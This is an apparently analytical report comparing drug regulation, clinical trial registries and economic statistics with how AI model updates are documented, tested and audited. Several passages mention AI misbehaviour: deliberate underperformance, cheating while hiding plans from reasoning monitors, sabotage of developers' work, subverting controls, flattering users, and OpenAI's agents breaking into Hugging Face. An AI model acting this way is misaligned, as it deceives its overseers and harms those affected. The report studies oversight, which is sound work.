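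A blinded trial, in which patients took each formula without knowing which it was, would be a better test of whether the formula or the expectation of harm caused the symptoms. ANSM's list of studies includes no such trial in patients. ANSM reviewed more than 30,000 reports and still had no hypothesis about the cause. Reports of serious cases later fell by 90 per cent, but this doesn't identify the cause either, because patients had been able to choose other levothyroxine products since October 2017.

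The French regulator's access was still valuable because its tests showed that a faulty batch or a wrong dose in the tablets was very unlikely. An outsider who suspects a fault in an AI developer's reward signal can rarely rule it out this way.

Even a bare announcement of a change can help. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes an earlier reformulation of levothyroxine, in 2011. Doctors saw patients with disturbed hormone levels but did not connect them with the tablets because nobody had told them about the new formula. Similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007 had already led to hundreds of reports. According to the same paper, the manufacturer had not passed this information to the Israeli health ministry. In France, the member of parliament Haury complained in *Les inquiétudes des utilisateurs du Levothyrox* that patients had received no warning about the new ingredients.

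### Trial registries

A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a study before they carry it out, including which treatment they will test, on whom, and which outcomes they will measure. They can later edit an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, but the site keeps the dated earlier versions.

The record matters because researchers who measure many outcomes can later choose to report only the most flattering ones. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20).

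Registration allows others to catch researchers who switch outcomes, though it does not stop the switching. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans or protocols. On average, the published articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and added about five undeclared outcomes. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

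A registry also shows which results are missing. US law requires many trials to post results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41 per cent had done so on time and 36 per cent had posted nothing. The FDA could fine late sponsors but had not yet fined any. The researchers could measure compliance only because the registry listed the trials that had not reported.

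AI developers' internal tests have no equivalent of a clinical trial registry. Anthropic chose to mention that it withheld full blackmail results for Haiku 4.5, which is how outsiders know. If a developer runs 30 safety tests and publishes 20, readers of the system card normally can't tell that ten are missing. A registry could record each test's name, scoring rule and date before the developer runs it on the final snapshot. The developer could keep the questions private to keep them out of training data, and deposit a digital fingerprint of the file to prove later that it hadn't changed them. A registry wouldn't show why a new model behaves differently, but it would make it harder for developers to report only the tests that improved.

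### Registries of patients and implants

Other registries follow patients after treatment and record exactly which product each one received. One, described in *Incidence of erythropoietin antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia* (Macdougall, Casadevall and colleagues, 2015), followed 15,333 kidney patients who injected Eprex or a rival drug under the skin after Eprex got its coated stoppers. It found three confirmed cases among Eprex patients (35.8 per 100,000 patient-years) and two among the others (14.0 per 100,000), a difference that could easily be chance.

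These results show that the disease is rare with the new syringe, but not that the coating solved the problem. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Eprex, 7.4 to 104.7 per 100,000, includes the 46 per 100,000 that Boven and colleagues calculated for uncoated syringes at the peak. The comparison is rough, because they relied on voluntary reports and probably missed some cases, but even 15,333 patients were too few to measure such a rare effect precisely.

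Registries work better when failures are more common. Australia's joint replacement registry records the model of almost every artificial joint that surgeons implant there, and whether the patient later needs another operation to replace it. In 2007 it identified an unusually high rate of repeat operations for the ASR, a metal hip implant from DePuy, another Johnson & Johnson company. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients had received one.

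*Five-Year Results of the ASR XL Acetabular System and the ASR Hip Resurfacing System* (de Steiger, Hang and colleagues, 2011) used the registry to show that 9.3 per cent of patients with the ASR version for total hip replacement had needed another operation within five years, compared with 3.4 per cent of those with other conventional hips. A surgeon who saw a few failures might have blamed the patients or the operation. With the registry, researchers could compare thousands of patients and tie the excess failures to one model without first knowing why it failed.

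Reports about AI products seldom identify the version so precisely. The complaints about Claude Code, for example, mixed up three separate faults. A registry of AI incidents would be more useful if each report included the model's identifier, the date, the settings and the version of the harness. Users often can't supply all of these, so the developer's software would have to attach them automatically. Even then, counting incidents would not give a failure rate unless the developer also disclosed how much people used each version.

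### Where the comparison fails

A drug is supposed to stay the same. When a company changes its factory, it has to show that the product still has the identity, strength and purity that the regulator approved. An AI developer changes a model because it wants the model to behave differently in some ways, so a rule that allowed only equivalent models would defeat the purpose. The developer would instead have to list which behaviours should change and which should not, and the second list has no obvious limit because people use chatbots for almost anything.

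Chemists know many properties of a drug, such as its purity, that affect how it works in the body, so they can check those properties after a change and often avoid a new clinical trial. AI developers have no comparable test, because nobody can yet determine from a model's weights how it will behave across all its uses.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, whereas the Australian registry took years to identify and measure the fault in the ASR hip, and Macdougall and colleagues followed some patients for up to three years. A similar registry for AI would often reach its conclusion about a model after the developer had replaced it. The finding might still matter if the successor had the same fault, but researchers would need to know what the two models had in common to judge that.

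AI models are in some ways easier to study than drugs. A researcher can give two snapshots the same prompt thousands of times, but a patient can't take the old and new Levothyrox together and learn what each would have done alone. The researcher can compare the snapshots only while both are available, and French patients likewise had little chance to compare the two formulas until the old one returned to pharmacies. Statistical agencies plan in advance for periods when the old and new versions overlap.

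### Approved plans for AI-enabled devices

Before making a certain type of manufacturing change, a drug manufacturer can submit a protocol to the FDA that specifies the tests it will run after the change and the results it must achieve. If the FDA approves the protocol, the manufacturer may be able to give shorter notice of changes of that type, or report them later.

Some medical devices contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. A company normally needs new authorisation from the FDA for an update that could significantly affect such a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, the company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan must describe the intended modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks (FDA, 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined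 Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without applying again.

Suppose a company's software finds tumours in chest scans, and the company expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from those scanners without changing the model's design or intended use. The plan would specify in advance which separate images to test the updated model on, how many tumours the model must find, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each group of patients. If the updated model failed the test, the company could not release it under the plan.

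Such a plan addresses the main difference between drugs and AI because it permits improvement within stated limits. It also helps outside researchers judge whether old findings still apply. A researcher who knows that an update changed only the training images can rule out a new design or purpose, but she would still have to repeat any test that might depend on the images. She could rely on the limits only if the company published that part of the plan.

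The method suits a device with one medical task better than a general chatbot, because nobody could list every use of a chatbot and set a pass mark for each. It also detects only the problems its tests measure, so a plan based on OpenAI's release tests of April 2025 would have allowed the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

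## Comparison with economic statistics agencies

Government statisticians also change their methods, and they have to do it without making decades of earlier figures useless. Economists compare today's unemployment and inflation with those of the 1970s, so they need to know how much of any difference comes from the method. Agencies can help in several ways, though they don't always use all of them. They can announce a change in advance, publish the new method, run the old and new methods side by side for a period, recalculate old figures with the new method, and keep every earlier version of a series.

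### The 1994 redesign of the unemployment survey

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, in which the Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 households a month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). By the early 1990s, the questionnaire had hardly changed since 1967. The manual told interviewers to ask anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the last week "keeping house or something else". The survey also used "layoff" to mean a temporary loss of work, although by then most people used it to mean a permanent one.

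In January 1994 the agencies switched to a new questionnaire, which interviewers read from laptops. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb report in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that BLS had described the overhaul in its own journal the previous September. From July 1992 to December 1993, the agencies had also tried the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households while the official survey continued with the old one. The unemployment rate for 1993 was half a percentage point higher in this parallel survey than in the official one, so BLS expected the new method to raise the official rate by about that much.

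That estimate was wrong. From January to May 1994, the agencies swapped the methods, using the new one in the official survey and the old one in the parallel survey. The parallel survey still showed the higher rate, although it should have shown the lower one if the new method had caused the difference.

Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, used the reversal to separate two effects. Let m be the effect of the new method and p the effect of being in the parallel survey, whichever method it used. The gap between the parallel and official rates was then:

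before January 1994: p + m

from January 1994: p − m

Half the difference between the two gaps is m, and half their sum is p. Polivka and Miller estimated m at 0.079 points and p at 0.41, which corresponds to gaps of about 0.49 and 0.33. The estimate for m was small enough to be due to chance. A separate model based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims also gave an effect of about 0.08 points.

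Supervisors suggested that the parallel survey's rate was higher because its interviewers had fewer households each, and so had more time to follow up those that didn't respond at first. Without the reversal, economists might have subtracted half a percentage point from every later unemployment rate to compare it with earlier ones. BLS has since added a note to the article by Cohany and colleagues, warning that some of its estimates were inaccurate and directing readers to the later study.

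Although the overall rate barely changed, some of the figures behind it changed a great deal. Polivka and Miller calculated factors by which researchers could multiply old figures to make them comparable with new ones:

| Measure | Old method, 1993 | Factor | Estimate for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 6.8% | 1.009 | 6.9% |
| Unemployment rate, men aged 65 and over | 3.2% | 1.69 | 5.4% |
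| Workers who are part-time | 17.5% | 1.098 | 19.2% |
| Workers who are part-time for economic reasons | 5.3% | 0.806 | 4.3% |
| Unemployed people who are returning to the workforce | 24.6% | 1.308 | 32.2% |

An economist who studied only the unemployment rate could safely ignore the redesign, but one who studied part-time work would have seen a sudden increase in January 1994 that came mostly from the change in questions. The old questionnaire had counted anyone who worked 35 hours in the survey week as full-time, even if they usually worked less.

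The overlap did not show which part of the redesign had caused each shift, because the agencies had changed the questions and introduced laptops at the same time. To separate the two effects, they would have had to ask the old questions on laptops, which they couldn't afford, or the new questions on paper, but the new questions were too complicated for paper. Cohany and colleagues concluded that the causes could not be completely separated, even though the two agencies had designed every part of the change themselves.

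Overlap periods are also expensive. Some of the reforms had been recommended in the 1970s. According to Polivka and Miller, the agencies tested several in the 1980s but did not adopt them because there was no money for a large overlap sample.

### A survey question with no overlap

A recent change to a survey question about AI shows what can go wrong without an overlap. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of US businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services", so a company that used AI only to write advertisements or organise its accounts could truthfully answer no. On 17 November, the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau announced the change on 3 December.

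According to the research group EIG, the rate was 10 per cent under the old question in September 2025 and 17.3 per cent under the new one in November. Later figures from the U.S. Census Bureau are consistent with this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports 18 per cent for November to January, and the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent from December to May. By late July the rate was 21.8 per cent, according to a table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied.

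Under the new question, AI use rose from 18 to 22 per cent, an increase of a little over a fifth. A chart that combined answers to the old and new questions would show AI use more than doubling in ten months, from 10 to 22 per cent, but 8 of those 12 points appeared when the question changed.

To put the July figure on the old scale, a researcher can link the two series. She assumes that the ratio between the answers to the two questions stays constant:

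10% × (22 / 18) ≈ 12%

If she uses the first result from the new question, 17.3 per cent, instead of the average for the first few months, she gets nearer 13 per cent. If she assumes instead that the new question always adds the same number of points, the old question would have given 10 + (22 − 18), or 14 per cent. Polivka and Miller calculated both kinds of adjustment for unemployment and recommended ratios for comparisons over long periods.

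The constant ratio is doubtful, partly because the ratio varied widely between industries when the question changed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the rate jumped by 47 per cent in professional services and 159 per cent in manufacturing. A rise of 4 points on the new scale would equal about 2.7 points on the old one if all the growth since then had come from industries like professional services, but only about 1.5 if it had all come from industries like manufacturing.

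The ratio also depends on what firms do with AI. If most new users had started using it to draft emails, the rate under the old question would hardly have changed. If firms that already used AI for emails had begun using it to make their products, that rate would have risen while the rate under the new question stayed the same. The ratio cannot stay constant forever either. If every firm eventually answered yes to the new question, a ratio of 1.8 would imply that 56 per cent of firms used AI in production, whatever the true share.

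Some of the jump was probably real, too. The old series ended in September, and the gap before the new one included a federal government shutdown. In Allen's figures, the old rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, so it might have risen by about another half a point before the new question began. Allen also reports results from a quarterly survey of individuals, in which the use of generative AI at work grew most in the quarter to November.

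The Bureau could have measured the ratio directly by giving the old wording to a random half of its sample. The survey received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. If the rates in the two halves had been 10 and 18 per cent, a single round would have given a ratio of 1.8, accurate to about 0.13 either way if the halves were simple random samples. Repeating this once or twice a year would have shown whether the ratio was changing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* shows that the Bureau did cognitively test a longer set of AI questions. Such testing can check whether people understand a question, but it can't show how much a new wording will change the national rate.

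The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of a presidential order. The question now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called artificial intelligence, and gives different examples. According to Kent Applied, the rate was 24.6 per cent in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the next two rounds. It had been rising by more than half a point per round since July and would have reached about 25.7 per cent on that trend, so the new wording may have lowered it slightly. But the difference is also small enough to be ordinary variation between rounds, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without an overlap between the two wordings.

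### Recalculating the past

Sometimes an agency can apply a new method to old data. BLS has improved the Consumer Price Index, its main measure of inflation, many times since the 1970s. In 1983 it began to measure homeowners' housing costs by what their homes would rent for. In 1999 it began to average many of the prices with geometric means. If the price of one product rises by 44 per cent and the price of a similar one stays the same, the ordinary average increase is 22 per cent, but the geometric average is 20 per cent (√1.44 = 1.2). The lower figure partly accounts for shoppers who switch to the cheaper product.

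BLS doesn't revise the official index to reflect such improvements. It publishes a separate research series, described on its *R-CPI-U-RS Homepage*, that estimates what inflation since 1978 would have been with current methods. Researchers can compare the two series to see which periods the changes in method affected most. The series differ substantially in many of the years before 1999 and very little after 2001. *R-CPI-U-RS changes over time*, a BLS table, lists the year of each change and describes how the research series allows for it.

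The recalculated history is an estimate. BLS often studied the effect of a new method over a short period and then extrapolated that effect to earlier years. It left out some improvements because it had no systematic way to estimate their effect on past figures.

AI researchers can do something similar when they change how they score a test, if they have saved the models' answers. The 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen and colleagues counted code as a failure if the model had put other text around it. With the saved answers, anyone could remove that text, run the code and recalculate the scores for both versions. To add a new question to the test, however, researchers need the old model as well.

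### Figures as they first appeared

Economic data can also change without any new survey, because agencies revise their estimates as more information arrives. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) traces the estimate of US economic growth for the first quarter of 1977. The government first put it at an annual rate of 5.2 per cent. Over the next few years the estimate rose to 9.6 per cent, and by 2000 it had fallen to 5.0. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would miss the large revisions between them.

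Croushore and Stark built an archive of economic data as it stood at each date, with a new version, or vintage, every three months from November 1965. The archive helps explain decisions that look odd in light of later data. In October 1992, US officials were considering ways to stimulate the economy. The data they had showed that it had grown at 2.9 and 1.5 per cent in the first two quarters of that year, but the data available in 2000 showed a healthy 4.3 and 4.0 per cent.

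The archive can also show whether a published finding depends on the version of the data. Croushore and Stark used newer data to recalculate the results of a 1990 paper by Kydland and Prescott and found them much the same. For example, the correlation between consumer spending and output rose from 0.82 to 0.88. They also rechecked a 1989 paper by Blanchard and Quah, which estimated how a sudden change in demand affects the economy. Most of its results were similar with the newer data, but the estimated effect on unemployment was much larger.

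Compiling the archive was slow because nobody had saved the data systematically at the time. Croushore, Stark and their assistants typed in most of the numbers from old printed reports, and they left out any figure whose publication date was uncertain. Adding to an existing archive is much easier. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now receives new versions at the end of every month.

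AI documents also need an archive with dated copies of every version, because developers revise their system cards, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, and replace their system prompts. Researchers could use it to check what information was available to an earlier author. A university library could start such an archive now at little cost, but reconstructing one ten years from now might be impossible.

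### An overlap period for AI models

Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that a new model will replace the current one on 1 June, and serves both until then. A researcher gives both models the same 1,000 questions in the same week, with the same settings. The old model fails 12 per cent of them and the new one 5 per cent. She can report a break of 7 percentage points, give or take about 2.4, alongside her earlier results. She can also count the questions that only the new model gets wrong, which the two averages don't show.

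The mistake over unemployment in 1993 shows why researchers should compare the old and new models under the same conditions. If the new model is available only as a preview, for example, the developer may serve it on less busy machines or with a longer default thinking time. A researcher might then credit the model with an improvement that came from those conditions. To check, she could run both models again after the new one becomes the default. If the gap between them changes much, she should suspect that the conditions affected the first comparison.

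An overlap can also reveal something about causes if the developer lets researchers combine old and new parts. Suppose the developer has replaced both the model and the harness, and the researcher tests all four combinations. The failure rates, which are invented, might be:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 6% |
| New model | 11% | 5% |

Here, the new harness accounts for 6 of the 7 points and the new model for 1. BLS would have needed a similar arrangement to separate the effect of its questions from that of the laptops. The method would have been useful during the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026, when all three faults Anthropic identified were in the harness. It won't always separate the effects this clearly, because an old model may not work properly with a new harness, and the two effects may interact.

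The table can't show what in the new model's training made the one-point difference. For that, the researcher would still need the developer's records.

Part of this system already exists, because OpenAI gives customers notice before it removes a dated snapshot from its API. But most people use AI through apps, where a developer can replace the model with little or no overlap, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

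Keeping an old model running uses computing power that the developer could sell or use for something else. It may also be unsafe. If a developer withdraws a model because it encourages users' delusions, the developer shouldn't have to keep offering it to the public for three months. The developer could offer the old model only to researchers, which would also cost less.

### Changing the measure or the thing measured

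The Census Bureau changed its measuring instrument when it reworded its question about AI use. Firms didn't suddenly start using more AI, so a researcher could reasonably try to put the old and new figures on one scale. When a developer replaces a model, the test can stay the same while the model it measures changes. If the failure rate falls from 12 to 5 per cent, 12 per cent is still the right figure for the old model and doesn't need correcting.

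A researcher can't reliably use the ratio of 5 to 12 to predict how the new model will do on a different test that she ran only on the old one, because the new model may have improved greatly at one task and become worse at another. Doing so would be like applying the ratio for professional services to manufacturing.

Linking does make sense when the AI test itself changes. A researcher can run the old and new tests on a single pinned model, which is like an economy that doesn't change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index team replaced or adapted most of the indicators in 2025. If the team had scored even a few companies on both the old and new lists, readers would have a better idea of how much of the fall in the average score came from the new list.

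Another difference is that BLS publishes its methods and keeps its interviewees' answers confidential, while AI developers keep their methods secret and sell their models' answers to anyone. Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy that BLS lacks, since no rival agency can profit from learning how BLS averages prices. That reason doesn't apply to an overlap period, which reveals only what customers could already observe by using both models.

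AI models also change much faster than economic surveys. The redesign of the unemployment survey took eight years, and an 18-month overlap would outlast many AI models. But a researcher can put thousands of questions to two models in a day, without waiting for monthly interviews, so an overlap of a few weeks might be enough for many tests. Studies of how people work with a model would need longer.

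Openness doesn't guarantee trust, even for an agency with no product to sell. BLS revises its monthly estimates of US jobs as more employers reply, and it publishes its method in advance. On 1 August 2025 it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump claimed without evidence that officials had rigged the figures, and he dismissed the head of the agency the same day. Publishing the method hadn't prevented the accusation, but it gave economists a basis for judging it. Users who accused Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power had much less information to judge by.

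## What auditors and regulators may see

AI developers won't publish their training records, but they show parts of them to selected outsiders under confidentiality agreements, and some laws require them to give documents to a regulator. An auditor who has seen a training record could tell other researchers whether a change affects their findings without revealing the change. How far they can rely on her statement depends on what she saw and what she is free to publish.

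### Testing before release

The most limited access is to the model itself before its public release. Testers work much as outside researchers do, but the developer may give them more access than the public will get. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the model's raw written reasoning, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

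Early testers may not see the version of a model that is released, because the developer may still be changing it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a statement by METR's predecessor, ARC, that it would have to test the final version of GPT-4, and do its own fine-tuning, before it could reliably judge the model's risks at launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, an improvement on what it did for o1.

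The problem recurred with GPT-5.5. OpenAI claimed to have fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, and its own testing campaigns found that the final configuration blocked every verified serious attempt to get help with cyberattacks. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

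### Answers about training

For its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR measured the model's abilities and used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI how it had trained the model. The measurements and the written reasoning could both mislead. For example, a model penalised in training for writing down plans to cheat might learn to cheat without writing anything down. A tester can't rule this out from transcripts, but the developer can easily say whether it trained the model that way.

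METR put its questions in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A few facts about training changed what METR could conclude from the same test scores.

The public report did not include the full answers. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had redacted further details and the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, but that this had no effect on its conclusions or tone. That may be true, but the exact wording matters to anyone using an answer for another purpose. For example, "We did not train on the model's reasoning" is a broader claim than "we did not train on it in the final stage".

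Written answers can also be honest but wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI cut the thinking time of one ChatGPT setting by mistake. An employee who was asked about that setting the following week might have replied in good faith that it had not changed.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to the main claims in an earlier questionnaire. This format is promising for judging old findings because an auditor can see which answers changed between releases. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

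### Unredacted reports

Anthropic went further when METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. It gave METR unredacted internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on them (METR (2025)).

Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the text of 11 February and a revised text of 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. In May, METR repeated the procedure for Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk by automating research. Outsiders can therefore see how METR's opinion changed as Anthropic revised the document.

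METR can read an unredacted report and still not see all the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

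In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. This is useful to know, but it covers only METR's conclusions about dangerous behaviour by AI agents, and a redacted fact that was irrelevant to those could still change someone else's finding.

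### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have also worked on site, at first for short periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days at OpenAI at first and six in the end, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and acknowledged in their report that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers.

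In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in response to do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

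Anthropic has largely kept its promise of access, though so far with only one evaluator. On 15 October 2026, it announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*). The team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

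OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms vary, and none amounts to what Altman promised:

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, but has no veto |
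| Apollo Research, at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and snapshots, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, tests of alignment after training, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

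OpenAI's agreement with METR covers misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

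Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe it fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

OpenAI's pilots are more interesting for attribution than these complaints suggest. One of the claims Apollo will test is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. For this, it will have snapshots, training data and a record of interventions. Xiao and Aranguri needed snapshots and training data to trace a fault in OLMo, and until now outsiders have seldom had them for a closed model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly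 the conditions and limits of its work. At the start of December that work had barely begun, and Transluce's six weeks were due to start later that month.

### What the law requires when a model changes

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the model's architecture and size, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That last item ought to cover reward signals, at least in outline. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, and they must keep it confidential.

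The Act's definition of a "substantial modification" applies to AI systems that need a conformity assessment, such as those in high-risk uses, and not to general-purpose models. It defines the term partly as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines treat everything the provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An ordinary post-training update therefore doesn't create a new model, however much it changes behaviour. The guidelines suggest that another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

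The provider must still update its documentation if the facts in it change. Companies that have signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also commit to keeping old versions of their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The code's safety chapter requires them to revise their risk report to the AI Office when a change, such as further post-training, seriously weakens the report's reasoning.

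This documentation is potentially the best official record of changes between releases. A regulator could compare two versions and see that a company had added a reward signal. But unlike the drug regulator, the AI Office receives the basic documentation only if it asks. The outline of training methods might also stay the same after a small change to one reward signal.

California and New York rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". New York's RAISE Act has the same rule and threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*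 (2026). The governor signed the act's final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes.

Neither law sets a measurable threshold for a substantial modification. New York instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and California requires much the same. A developer could reasonably count only updates that make a model more capable of causing a catastrophe, since that is the danger both laws address. By that standard, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would not have qualified. A New York office with rulemaking power may eventually settle the question there. An earlier draft of California's law let the attorney general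 revise its definitions, but the final version only lets a state department recommend changes to the legislature (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

Even if the update did count, it might make little difference to researchers. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could complete the report without mentioning a new reward signal. Some companies already publish more than this for updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a system card for a revision of an existing model, reports safety results, including new tests for teenage users.

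Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers have no right to see them. Officials can share the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)).

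None of this creates a general duty to admit auditors. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains, which is a weaker requirement than having to use them. An audit law such as Illinois's could fill part of that gap, but it would help someone with a finding about an earlier release only if the auditor checked what had changed since that release and published the results.

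### Can other researchers rely on an auditor?

Suppose the researcher who found that a model gives worse medical advice when questions contain spelling mistakes could ask an embedded evaluator whether any later update had added misspelt text to post-training. From a yes or no, she could judge whether her finding was likely to be out of date, and a competitor would learn very little.

The developer would have to limit how many such questions it answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a rival who could ask enough questions might reconstruct much of the training method. A sensible rule might be to accept only questions about published findings and to let the evaluator choose among them.

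How far readers can trust the answer depends partly on how much of the record the auditor could search. In the earlier example with invented numbers, narrow training, broad training and test recognition were equally likely explanations for a passed safety test, and the chance of failure in a fresh scenario was 0.4. An auditor who searched the whole training record and found no scenarios like the test would lower it to 0.3. Now suppose that she could search only half the record, and would have missed the scenarios half the time if they existed. When she reports finding nothing, the probability of narrow training falls from 1/3 to:

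(1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3) = 0.2

The other two explanations rise to 0.4 each, and the chance of failure becomes:

(0.2 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.36

Her report is then worth less than half as much, though it could be worded the same in both cases. So it matters that Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

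If a developer can stop an auditor from publishing an unfavourable answer, a missing answer may mean either that nobody asked or that the answer was bad. Anthropic's terms for METR largely avoid this problem, because METR can publish without permission and say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something an employee said, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

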